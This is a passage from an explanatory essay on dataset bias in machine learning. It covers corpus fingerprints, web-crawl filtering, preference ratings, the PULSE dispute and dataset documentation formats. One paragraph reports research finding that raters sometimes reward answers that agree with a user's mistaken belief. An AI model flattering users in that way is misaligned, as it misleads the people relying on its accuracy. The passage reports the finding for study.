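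The differences affected how well programs performed. On a standard 100-point measure, programs that learned to recognise pictures with cars averaged 53.4 on new images from the collection they had trained on and 27.5 on images from the other collections.

Part of the problem was the pictures *without* cars, which a program also needs. Each collection had only a small sample of everything in the world that isn't a car. When Torralba and Efros kept a collection's own cars but mixed in car-free pictures from all six collections in this test, performance fell by about 20% for three popular collections.

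Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using three far larger collections: YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). A neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. With six collections, its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% by chance. Twenty people with a background in machine learning, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4% with the three collections.

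As a check, Liu and He drew three random sets of images from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small training sets but did no better than chance on new images, as expected when datasets are random samples of the same thing. Networks can tell new images from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, so at most one of these datasets can be a random sample of the visual world.

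Losing the game is much weaker evidence than winning it, because collections can share the same bias. The three random parts of YFCC are indistinguishable, but they all consist of Flickr images and share whatever is peculiar to Flickr. Winning also doesn't show which collection is unrepresentative, or whether the difference matters for a particular use.

To find out which differences the network was using, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had another program describe each image in one sentence. A classifier given only these sentences identified the right collection 63.8% of the time. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp had more single objects on plain backgrounds. The researchers attribute this partly to Flickr, where people share personal photos and landscapes, and partly to DataComp's filters, which favoured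 images resembling those in ImageNet.

A filter of that kind can pass on ImageNet's biases. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater, although the animals spend nearly all their lives at sea. ImageNet is therefore a bad sample of where these turtles live, though it may be a reasonable sample of where people photograph them.

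Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that networks can use traces of resizing to tell which collection an image came from. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to one format leaves these faint traces. The researchers showed trained networks 1,000 meaningless patterns of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. They then had a program sort real images into three groups by content, without telling it the sources. The groups matched the collections 46.95% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content between the collections.

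The traces seem real, but the sorting test probably understates how much the content differs. A program that has to make three groups will use the contrasts that stand out most, which may not be the ones that separate the collections. The captions are better evidence, because a sentence about a picture should contain little or no information about its size in pixels.

The superficial clues may matter more in medical images. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that networks recognised the source of chest X-rays mainly by brightness and texture, and that anatomy was largely irrelevant. If every example of a disease has similar brightness, a diagnostic program may miss the disease in a lighter or darker scan, which could harm patients.

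### What a web crawl is a sample of

The same game works with the text that developers use to train language models. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied it to collections that their makers had filtered from Common Crawl by similar methods. A small language model distinguished passages from two of them, C4 and FineWeb, with 87.4% accuracy, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Stripping out formatting such as line breaks and bullet points reduced the model's accuracy to 72.4%. (In an earlier version Mansour and Heckel called such differences "bias", but they switched to "fingerprints" so that readers wouldn't think of racism or sexism.)

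With two datasets, the accuracy also says how unrepresentative they must be. Let d(A, B) be the total variation distance between datasets A and B, the measure that came to 0.3 for the tram files with seven supporters. If a program sees equally many passages from each, its accuracy *a* can't exceed (1 + d(A, B))/2, so

d(A, B) ≥ 2a − 1.

For any target population W, the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to W plus the distance from W to B. At least one of the two datasets must therefore be at least a − 0.5 from W. For C4 and FineWeb, this minimum distance is 0.37, or 0.22 without the formatting.

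It is much less clear what W should be. It could be every public web page, everything that English speakers write, or the requests people will make of a chatbot. C4 doesn't look like a good sample of any of them. Its makers took a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019 and filtered it down to 365 million English documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Google's patent archive contributed more text than any other website. Some of the patents were machine translations, and some of those came from imperfect scans of paper documents.

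Dodge and colleagues also estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. Server location is only a rough guide to where authors live, because many websites use data centres abroad, but that seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

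A developer might argue that wide coverage matters more than correct proportions in a language model's training data. Mansour and Heckel's results partly support this. They trained one small model on each of seven web collections and another on an equal mixture of all seven, using the same total amount of text for each model. They compared the models by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each single-source model did best on its own source, while the mixture model came second on every source and first on two outside tests.

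The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb restricted to educational pages, had a perplexity of 66.3 on a broad test that included Twitter, Reddit and computer code, compared with 41.2 for the model trained on the mixture (lower is better). FineWeb-Edu's narrowness hurts performance on varied text but improves models' results on exam-style questions.

### Whose writing survives the filters

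Builders of web corpora discard most of the text they collect. Dodge and colleagues compared the sizes of three versions of C4 in tokens, which here are roughly words.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After all filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

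C4 excludes every document that contains any word on a blocklist of "bad" words. The list was itself reused, having been compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text, so the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept. A long document has more chances to include a listed word, however serious its subject. In a sample of the excluded documents, only 31% were in clusters that were mostly sexual, and other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

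The researchers used a program that estimates dialect and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation.

After filtering, 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share before the blocklist was only about 0.11%. The blocklist therefore removed a large part of the few documents in the dialect, but most of the scarcity had other causes. People may write differently on websites than they speak in conversation, and earlier filters may have discarded some of the dialect. The program used to identify the dialect was also trained on tweets, so it may have missed some examples in longer documents.

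Language identification is one of those earlier filters. C4 includes only pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be in English. In *AboutMe* (2024), Li Lucy and colleagues tested ten language and quality filters on websites whose creators had described themselves, and found that language identification can fail to recognize English from some parts of the world.

Filtering text for quality can bias a dataset. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on American school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

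Later corpora use longer chains of filters. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes filtering pages by web address, language, repetition and quality, with some filters borrowed from C4, and then removing near-duplicates. To make FineWeb-Edu, the team had a language model rate the educational value of several hundred thousand pages, trained a filter on the ratings and discarded more than nine-tenths of FineWeb. The ratings are labels, so label bias at this step would cause sampling bias in the corpus. If the rating model undervalued well-informed pages in some dialect, the filter would exclude those pages from the data used to train later models.

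Removing duplicates also affects how much weight a dataset gives to different people's writing. FineWeb was deduplicated separately for each crawl, so a page that stayed online through ten crawls could enter the corpus ten times. An institution's permanent pages may therefore carry more weight than posts that their authors soon deleted.

FineWeb2, released by the same team in 2025, adapts the filters to more than 1,000 languages, because rules designed for English can discard good pages in a language with different punctuation or word lengths. It also deliberately repeats some documents, depending on their quality and how often they appeared in the crawls. The Common Pile, released the same year by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. This avoids many copyright problems but favours groups that routinely publish on those terms, such as scientists,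 government agencies and programmers.

The C4 audit still has some of the clearest figures on whose writing a filter removes, but they describe pages from 2019 and a blocklist that other corpora may not use. Mansour and Heckel counted topics in newer collections and found, for example, that those with more elaborate quality filters contain much less advertising. These topic counts are of little help in determining whose writing the filters removed.

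### Preference ratings

After training a model on web text, developers usually refine it with *preference ratings*, in which people choose the better of two answers. To refine InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. If the ratings are supposed to reflect what the model's users want, such a small and unusual group could easily introduce sampling bias.

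When several contractors judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and contractors made mistakes independently, each would be right about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But the agreement would also be about 73% if nobody made mistakes and 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other. More ratings per comparison would help only if the disagreement came from mistakes.

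Ratings can also have label bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user's mistaken belief over a correct answer. If the ratings are meant to measure accuracy, these labels are wrong, and the errors are concentrated in conversations where the user is mistaken.

If the ratings are only meant to record what people like, the same labels are correct. Someone who objects to training a model on them is then objecting to historical bias, because the data accurately record a taste that they think a model shouldn't learn. Ratings that favour stereotyped answers can likewise be classified as label bias or historical bias, depending on what the ratings are meant to record.

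Developers also reuse ratings. In 2022 Anthropic published a large dataset of crowd workers' comparisons between answers from the models of the time, and other developers have trained newer models on it. People's choices between two weak answers may not reliably predict which of two much better answers they would prefer.

### Text and images from other models

Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, and this data can retain recognizable features of the collections those other models were trained on. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three language models, each trained on a different web collection. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the right one for 89.15% of the generated passages, compared with 89.76% of the original passages. Zeng and colleagues did a similar experiment with image generators and got 77.6%, compared with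 82.0% for real images. A model trained on such output is therefore influenced by how the original collection was selected, though its developers may never have seen that collection.

Generated data can also lose rare cases. Suppose a model writes documents in African American English at the rate found in C4, 0.07%. A batch of 1,000 documents would have about a 50% chance of containing none, and a second model trained only on that batch would then have no examples to learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original distribution first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the damage stays limited if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it.

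When the generated data are answers to questions, the first model is in effect the annotator, so its mistakes can introduce label bias. Stereotypes it accurately learned from its own training text might instead be called historical bias.

All of this is harder to check when a developer doesn't disclose the source of generated data, though outsiders can sometimes find hints. Mansour and Heckel trained a small classifier to distinguish answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o from those by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. On one popular set of prompts, it was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to chance, although it could tell most other pairs of models apart. They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. In a separate test, they trained a third model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, and a stronger classifier's accuracy at telling that model's answers from GPT-4o's fell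 from 97.4% to 79.8%. This shows that copying can produce such a resemblance, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied, and the stronger classifier was still right about 70% of the time on DeepSeek's answers.

### Datasets with missing histories

People who reuse a dataset need to know where it came from, but that information often gets lost as others copy, combine and repackage the data. In the first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets for training language models. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of datasets, and more than 50% of the licences they did list were wrong.

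A licence is one of the simplest facts about a dataset, so a site that lists the wrong one may well also have wrong or missing information about how the cases were chosen or who labelled them. The licence error itself doesn't make any estimate too high or too low.

The group's next audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), covered 14,000 web domains that supply text to C4 and similar corpora. Between 2023 and 2024, so many website owners asked crawlers not to collect their pages that about 5% of C4's text became fully restricted, as did 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. If developers respect these requests, a new crawl made in the same way as C4 will have a different sampling bias, with less text from professional publishers and more from sites whose owners don't object to crawling or haven't considered it.

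Later in 2024 the initiative extended its work to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets released since 1990. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources that restricted its use. The datasets included a growing number of languages and countries, but by relative measures their coverage had not improved significantly since 2013. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and reported that models released without their training data had overtaken fully open ones for the first time.

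## Whether biased data explain biased systems

When a system harms people, its critics and its makers often blame the training data. They may be right, but a fault in the data may be only part of the cause, and finding it doesn't settle who should have prevented the harm. Both issues came up in June 2020, when AI researchers argued about a program that had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man.

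### The PULSE dispute

PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns small, blurred portraits into sharp ones. It can't recover the original face, because many different faces shrink to the same blur (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020). Enlarging a picture from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 means producing 4,096 pixels for each one in the input. PULSE searches through the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that shrinks to match the input. PULSE needs no training of its own, but StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr.

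After a Twitter user posted the Obama picture, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ contained mainly white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" (quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*).

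LeCun answered in a thread of 17 tweets, much of which Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient. He pointed out that he hadn't said systems were biased *only* when data were, and listed five causes of social bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. But he thought data were the main cause in modern systems. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of an image a program should use, and those choices could introduce bias. Neural networks now learn their own features from raw pixels, and LeCun argued that choosing one standard kind of network over another doesn't favour any group of people.

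Gebru's objection was broader. In a tutorial that month, she said that many people had learned to ask for more diverse datasets but their understanding had stopped there. VentureBeat quotes her main message, that fairness isn't just about datasets or maths but "about society as well". For instance, a face-recognition program could work equally well on everyone and still help a government to persecute its critics.

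LeCun was mainly explaining one program's output, while Gebru was discussing what makes such programs harmful, so to that extent both could be right. But El Mahdi El Mhamdi, among others, disputed LeCun's account of the cause. He argued that a system trained on the whole American population could still make almost everyone look white, depending on how its designers measured error. Suppose 70% of the people whose portraits produce the same blurred image when shrunk are white. A program that always returns the most likely kind of face will make all of them white, even if it learned from a perfect sample. The translation program that called every nurse "she" had the same fault.

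As a remedy, LeCun suggested showing the network every category of person equally often during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this was an algorithmic choice too.

Data can also shape a method before anyone trains the final system. David Ha, a researcher at Google, pointed out that if the field measures progress on biased data, its methods will come to suit such data. Menon and colleagues tested PULSE on a standard set of celebrity portraits, almost 90% of which show white people, and it found a match every time. They noticed the problem only with photographs from outside that set.

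### Retraining on balanced faces

Menon and colleagues responded by adding a section on bias to their paper. They tried searching different regions of StyleGAN's range and starting from more random points, but neither seemed to help. They concluded that StyleGAN itself produced white faces much more often than others, and cited an analysis that classified 72.6% of the model's faces as white.

The PULSE researchers ran their existing system on FairFace, a racially balanced collection of faces, and counted how often it found a generated face that matched the blurred input when shrunk. It did so for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces. The test did not check the generated face's race, so a white man who matched Obama's blurred photo would have counted as a success. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,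 wrongly says that the researchers trained PULSE on more diverse data and got 79% to 90% accuracy on race.

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues ran something close to the experiment LeCun had proposed. They used FairFace, which has about 87,000 training faces spread fairly evenly over seven racial categories, and a subset of about 20,000 that was more than 80% white. They trained PULSE's generator and four other methods on each dataset, then enlarged 1,400 new portraits, 200 from each category. The table shows how often a race classifier put the result in a different category from the original.

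| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp, a version of pSp designed to be fairer | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling, also designed for fairness | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

The results for DDRM support LeCun, since changing the data nearly halved its errors. But switching from DDRM to Posterior Sampling, while keeping the mostly white faces, would have cut the errors by about as much, from 68% to 33%. Calling either the data or the method *the* cause of DDRM's errors would therefore be arbitrary.

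PULSE improved much less. In another test, the researchers averaged many faces and shrank the result to 16 pixels, which left almost no information about race. With mostly white training data, PULSE turned nearly all of these images into white faces. With balanced data, it produced almost entirely Southeast Asian or Latino faces and no white ones. LeCun was right that different data would change the faces, but the races were still unevenly represented.

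The comparison is imperfect because the balanced collection was four times as large, which may account for some of the improvement, and because the race classifier makes mistakes. Both problems have less effect on the comparison between methods trained on the same faces.

### Where a bias is and who is responsible

Stinson argues that disputes like this one confuse two questions: where in a system a bias arises and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Careful data collectors and well-meaning programmers can still produce a lopsided dataset or an unfair model. On responsibility, Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which means knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which means being unaware of a risk one should have known about.

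Biased data don't always explain a biased system. Some Toronto school boards filled online classes in alphabetical order, so children with surnames late in the alphabet had to wait. They would have waited even if the lists of pupils had been complete and correctly spelled. Stinson calculated from the 2000 American census that 6.8% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white Americans. The boards could have addressed the problem by changing the sorting rule or hiring teachers sooner. It is harder to say whether they were negligent, because it isn't clear that they should have foreseen the delay.

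Stinson also describes a result by Ghadiri and colleagues about *k-means*, a standard method of dividing data into clusters. The method places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose a council uses it to place two clinics on a long road. Fifty people live at the start of the road, 50 live 10 km along it, and a separate community of five lives at 20 km. The method puts one clinic at the start and the other at 10.9 km. The five people must travel 9.1 km, while everyone else travels less than 1 km.

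Everyone is in this dataset and every address is right. The result comes from the decision to minimise the total, which gives a small group little weight. Ghadiri and colleagues devised a version that minimises the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off. It would move the second clinic to 15.9 km, so the five people would travel 4.1 km and 50 others would travel 5.9 km. The council might reasonably prefer either plan, but checking the addresses won't help it choose.

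The UK's 2020 exam grades are a harder case. After the pandemic forced officials to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide university places, they used an algorithm to bring teachers' grades in line with earlier years' results. On average, it lowered grades at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and raised them at private schools. The model relied heavily on each school's past results. If 5% of a school's pupils had failed in the past, the bottom 5% failed in 2020, whatever their own record. Pupils also couldn't get an A*, the top grade, at a school where nobody had ever earned one.

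Stinson thinks the model was at fault because it tied each pupil's grade too tightly to the school's past. Stinson finds no fault in the training data, which covered every school, and thinks it was reasonable to use a school's history to correct for generous marking.

A critic could answer that the records were biased for this use, since they were a good guide to schools but a bad guide to an unusually able pupil at a weak school. That seems right on the relational view of bias. But recognizing this bias wouldn't have helped officials repair the data, because nobody could supply the results of exams that hadn't taken place. Officials could change how they awarded grades, and after days of protest they reversed the algorithm's decisions.

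### How design can widen a gap

Even when a dataset has a gap, engineers' decisions affect how much harm the gap causes. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, criticises the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Real data are messy, and developers can't foresee every feature that might cause trouble, so they can't rely only on repairing the data. Improving the model's design may also be easier than collecting comprehensive data.

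Some of the evidence comes from *pruning*, in which engineers remove many of a neural network's connections so it can run on a small device such as a phone. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruned networks kept almost the same overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small set of images. The losses barely changed the average because so few images were affected.

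Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) report in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that compression tends to reduce a model's accuracy most on whatever is rare in the data. One of their experiments used a network that recognised blond hair in celebrity portraits. Removing 95% of its connections raised the rate at which it wrongly identified people as blond by about 50% for men and 6% for everyone else, according to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021).

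*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), however, found that pruning could remove up to about 90% of a network's connections without making it more biased, if engineers used a particular pruning method and then trained the network further. This weakens the case against pruning but strengthens Hooker's main argument, because the outcome depended on the engineers' method.

*Differential privacy* can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. It means training a model so that it reveals little about whether any particular person was in the data. One common version limits how far each record can change the model and adds random noise. Suppose it caps each person's influence at one unit and adds about 50 units of noise. A thousand people whose records push the model in the same direction will outweigh the noise, but 20 won't. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan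 and Shmatikov, 2019) found that a program trained this way to guess gender from faces was much less accurate for Black people than for white people, and that the gap was smaller without the privacy protection.

Removing the privacy protection might harm the same people. Stinson notes that people with unusual records, such as those with disabilities, are easier to identify in a dataset, but that hiding their identities can blur their data so much that they effectively disappear from it.

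A defender of LeCun would be partly right to say that the data were still the underlying cause, because they included few of the people who fared worse. But the same data produced a smaller gap before the engineers pruned the network or added noise.

### The critique from power

LeCun and Hooker both look for causes inside the system. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that this search distracts from the people who decide what systems to build. In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its software didn't recognise their names as real. One explanation is that the training data contained too few such names. Miceli and colleagues call this approach "not wrong" but insufficient, because it leaves out who decides what counts as a real name and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy.

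They make a similar argument about annotators. Annotators usually follow instructions from managers and clients, and those on online platforms risk a ban if they don't. The ones Miceli and colleagues interviewed in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour. Yet researchers often treat biased labels as the product of annotators' personal opinions and try to correct the workers. If a client's instructions define a category badly, careful workers will produce bad labels, and replacing the workers won't help.

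Miceli and colleagues also say that data are always biased, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge them. This claim is too strong, as the random sample from Guatemala's police archives suggests. Their argument about power doesn't depend on it, because people can use an accurate dataset for a bad purpose.

The best reply to them is that anyone who wants to repair a system still has to know what is wrong with it. Facebook's critics could campaign against the real-name policy, but while it lasted, people with Indigenous names needed software that accepted those names. With the health-spending software, replacing the cost label removed most of the excess illness among Black patients, which more data of the same kind would not have done. Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped study that software, argued more generally in an article quoted in Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* that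 discrimination by algorithm "can be more readily discovered and more easily fixed".

In the same piece, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane says that developers should first ask whether a tool is necessary. Her example is a program that could supposedly tell people's sexuality from their faces. Knowing what was wrong with its data would not make that program worth building. But when a hospital has to choose which patients get extra nursing, rejecting software leaves the choice to people, who may also be biased.

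A precise diagnosis can also help those who care about power. Saying "the company used spending as a measure of illness" instead of "the data were biased" points to a decision that someone made and could be asked to defend. Tech Policy Press' *getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* doubts that this kind of search finds anything, and says of Amazon's recruiting program that "we aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them". People do choose which causes to look for, but an experiment can test whether a different label or method would have changed the result, as the tests on health records and faces did.

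### As an explanation and as an excuse

Blaming a system's bias on biased data is a claim about what would have happened with other data. For PULSE, the claim is true if it means that a generator trained on balanced faces would have shown fewer people as white, but false if it means that such a generator would have treated every race alike. No correction of the records would have helped with the alphabetical classes. Anyone who blames the data should therefore be able to say which records were at fault, what was wrong with them for that use, and how much better the system would have done without the fault.

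Even when biased data explain a biased system, they may be a poor excuse, because people choose datasets. Menon and colleagues chose to use the StyleGAN portraits in PULSE, although *Gender Shades* had warned two years earlier that standard face collections contained too few darker-skinned people. They could say in their defence that they had used the field's usual data and that their face generator was meant "purely as an art project". LeCun thought that engineers who deploy products should be more careful than researchers, because a biased product does more damage than a biased paper. Deborah Raji, who had helped repeat the *Gender Shades* audit, objected that research sets the norms that engineers follow.

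Some developers use the excuse more broadly. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* describes interviews in which some developers and entrepreneurs said they had no obligation to correct the bias in their systems because it was unintentional. One said, "we're using the data we can get". This may be a fair explanation for the dataset's flaws, but it gives patients a much weaker justification for the system's release, because a developer who knows that the data are biased can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. In Douglas's terms, releasing the system anyway is reckless if the risk is unreasonable.

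## What to document about a dataset

The most useful things to document about a dataset are facts that nobody could work out from the records, such as which cases its creators left out or why they chose a particular label. Identical files can be produced in very different ways, and the creators may be the only people who know how theirs was made. Developers often get datasets from people they have never met, so if the creators don't write these facts down, later users may have no way to find out.

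### What each kind of bias calls for

The makers of a dataset should name the population they had in mind, because users have to compare the cases with a target population to judge sampling bias. They should also name the sampling frame, list the rules for excluding cases, and report how many people dropped out or didn't answer. These counts are more useful when split by group. An overall response rate of 77%, for example, can hide rates of 84% for men and 57% for women. Users rarely know how likely each group was to be included, but counts of who dropped out at each stage are often the closest substitute.

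For labels, the record should list the construct next to the proxy. If the makers of the hospital software had written "construct: need for care; proxy: next year's costs", a reader might well have asked whether equally sick people cost the same. Users also need to know who assigned the labels and what instructions they had. The dataset's makers should keep every annotator's answer, or at least report how often annotators disagreed. If they checked some labels against a better measure, they should report the mistakes in each direction for each group, because a single accuracy figure would not show that all the mistakes of a recruiter like Boyd favoured men.

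Historical bias can be present even when every record is accurate, so users need to know which institutions produced the data, in what period and under what rules. These facts can affect even routine columns. Ciston cites research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza, who found that European countries recorded migrants' education and marital status in different categories, and that the categories reflected how each country saw the people it was cataloguing. The dataset's makers should also name uses they advise against. For the payroll file, "Do not use past pay to set salaries" is more useful than "may contain historical bias" because users can act on it.

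Describing what happened is more useful than naming a type of bias. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* calls the health-spending case a classic example of "selection bias and proxy bias". But the main fault was in the label, and a developer who read only "selection bias" might collect data on more patients and keep predicting costs.

### A record for the hiring data

The table shows how the company from the hiring example could document its 200 past applicants. The details that did not appear earlier are invented.

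| Entry | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Target population | Next year's applicants, about 500 women and 500 men |
| Frame | Applications through the company's website, 2022 to 2024 |
| Exclusions | Anyone without a skills-test score |
| Non-response | 190 men and 70 women applied; 160 men (84%) and 40 women (57%) took the test |
| Construct | Ability to do the job |
| Proxy | A recruiter's mark, "suitable" or "unsuitable" |
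| Labeller and instructions | One recruiter, who saw each applicant's name and had to answer the question "Would this person fit into the team?" |
| Disagreement, by group | A second recruiter re-marked all 40 women and 40 randomly chosen men without seeing names or gender. The number of suitable women rose from 12 to 20, with eight marks going up and none down. The number of suitable men stayed at 20, with two marks going each way |
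| Institutions and period | Until 2024 the company found most applicants through its own engineers, nearly all of them men |
| Suitable use | Studying how the first recruiter made decisions |
| Uses advised against | Ranking applicants; estimating how many women could do the job |

Unlike the 200 rows, this record shows that 30 women applied but didn't take the test. The recruiter would have passed 17% of the women who applied if she had rejected all 30, and 60% if she had accepted them all. For men, the same range is only 42% to 58%. The company could narrow the range for women by asking some of the 30 why they dropped out.

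The second recruiter's marks are evidence of label bias. If the eight changes among the women had been random mistakes, the chance of all eight being in the same direction would have been less than 1%. Only a better test of ability, such as a trial week at work, could prove that the second recruiter was right. But the first recruiter's instructions already give us reason to doubt the first marks, because someone can be good at a job without seeming to "fit into the team".

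The entry on institutions helps explain why so few women applied. Readers will disagree about whether the company's old way of finding applicants was unjust or merely narrow, but they can all see that the next group of applicants may be different. Most of the record would take an hour or two to write, but re-marking 80 applications at five minutes each would take a little under seven hours.

### The main formats

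*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known template. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its behavior and intended use. The questions cover the life of a dataset, from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. Makers have to say whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, what larger set it came from and how anyone checked that it was representative. They also say when the data was collected and when its content was created, because a recent crawl of old news articles describes the world at the time of the articles. Another question is whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset.

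Datasheets cover labels less thoroughly. Dataset creators describe the label, any known errors, who collected the data and how much they were paid, but there are no questions specifically about the construct the label is meant to measure, the annotators' instructions or their disagreements. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove that a dataset measures what it should, although it may contain enough information to show that it doesn't.

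Timnit Gebru and her colleagues tested drafts of the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers deleted that section and spread factual questions on the same matters through the rest of the datasheet. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no.

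Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018 for documenting language datasets. These provide some of the missing information about labels by describing the annotators as well as the speakers, including their age, gender and native language. A data statement for the tweets in African American English would have shown whether any of the annotators knew the dialect.

Sarah Holland and colleagues modelled the *Dataset Nutrition Label*, also from 2018, on food labels. It consists of short modules, some of which a program can fill in. One module compares a column of the dataset with outside figures such as census data. This comparison is more useful for detecting sampling bias than any description of the dataset alone. A later version of the label added alerts about particular uses.

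*Data Cards*, which Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google described in 2022, present information in layers. A newcomer can stop at the overview, while a specialist can read on to the reasons for the makers' choices. The template has fields for the sampling method, the annotators' instructions and how the makers settled disagreements.

*Croissant* is a format for documenting datasets in a way that software can read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024. An extension has fields for known biases, limitations, annotators' demographics and the number of labels per item. A search program could use these fields to find, for example, every collection of English speech with at least three labels per recording. But dataset creators describe biases in their own words, so a file can pass the automatic checks even if its entry on bias is useless. NeurIPS, one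 of the largest AI conferences, began requiring Croissant files for new datasets in 2025.

More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the *STANDING Together* recommendations on health data, published in December 2024. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Users need their own recommendations because the people who make a dataset can't know every use in advance. A developer should work out which groups of patients her product might harm, then check how well the data cover those groups and how well the product works for them.

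| Format | Sampling | Labels | History and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Larger set, sampling strategy, checks of representativeness | Description of the label, known errors | Period the data describe; tasks to avoid |
| Data statements | Reasons for choosing the texts; who the speakers are | Who the annotators are | Time, place and situation of the speech |
| Nutrition Label | Statistics and comparison with outside data | Little | Alerts about particular uses |
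| Data Cards | Sampling methods and criteria | Annotators, instructions, handling of disagreement | Suitable and unsuitable uses; reasons for choices |
| Croissant with its extension | Collection method, known biases | Annotators' demographics, labels per item | Intended uses, limitations, social impact |
| STANDING Together | Groups present, missing or too small | How the makers recorded traits such as ethnicity | Known biases; checks by the user |

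No single format suits every dataset. A small company could fill in the hiring table and attach a Croissant file so that other people's programs can find the dataset.

### How much people write down

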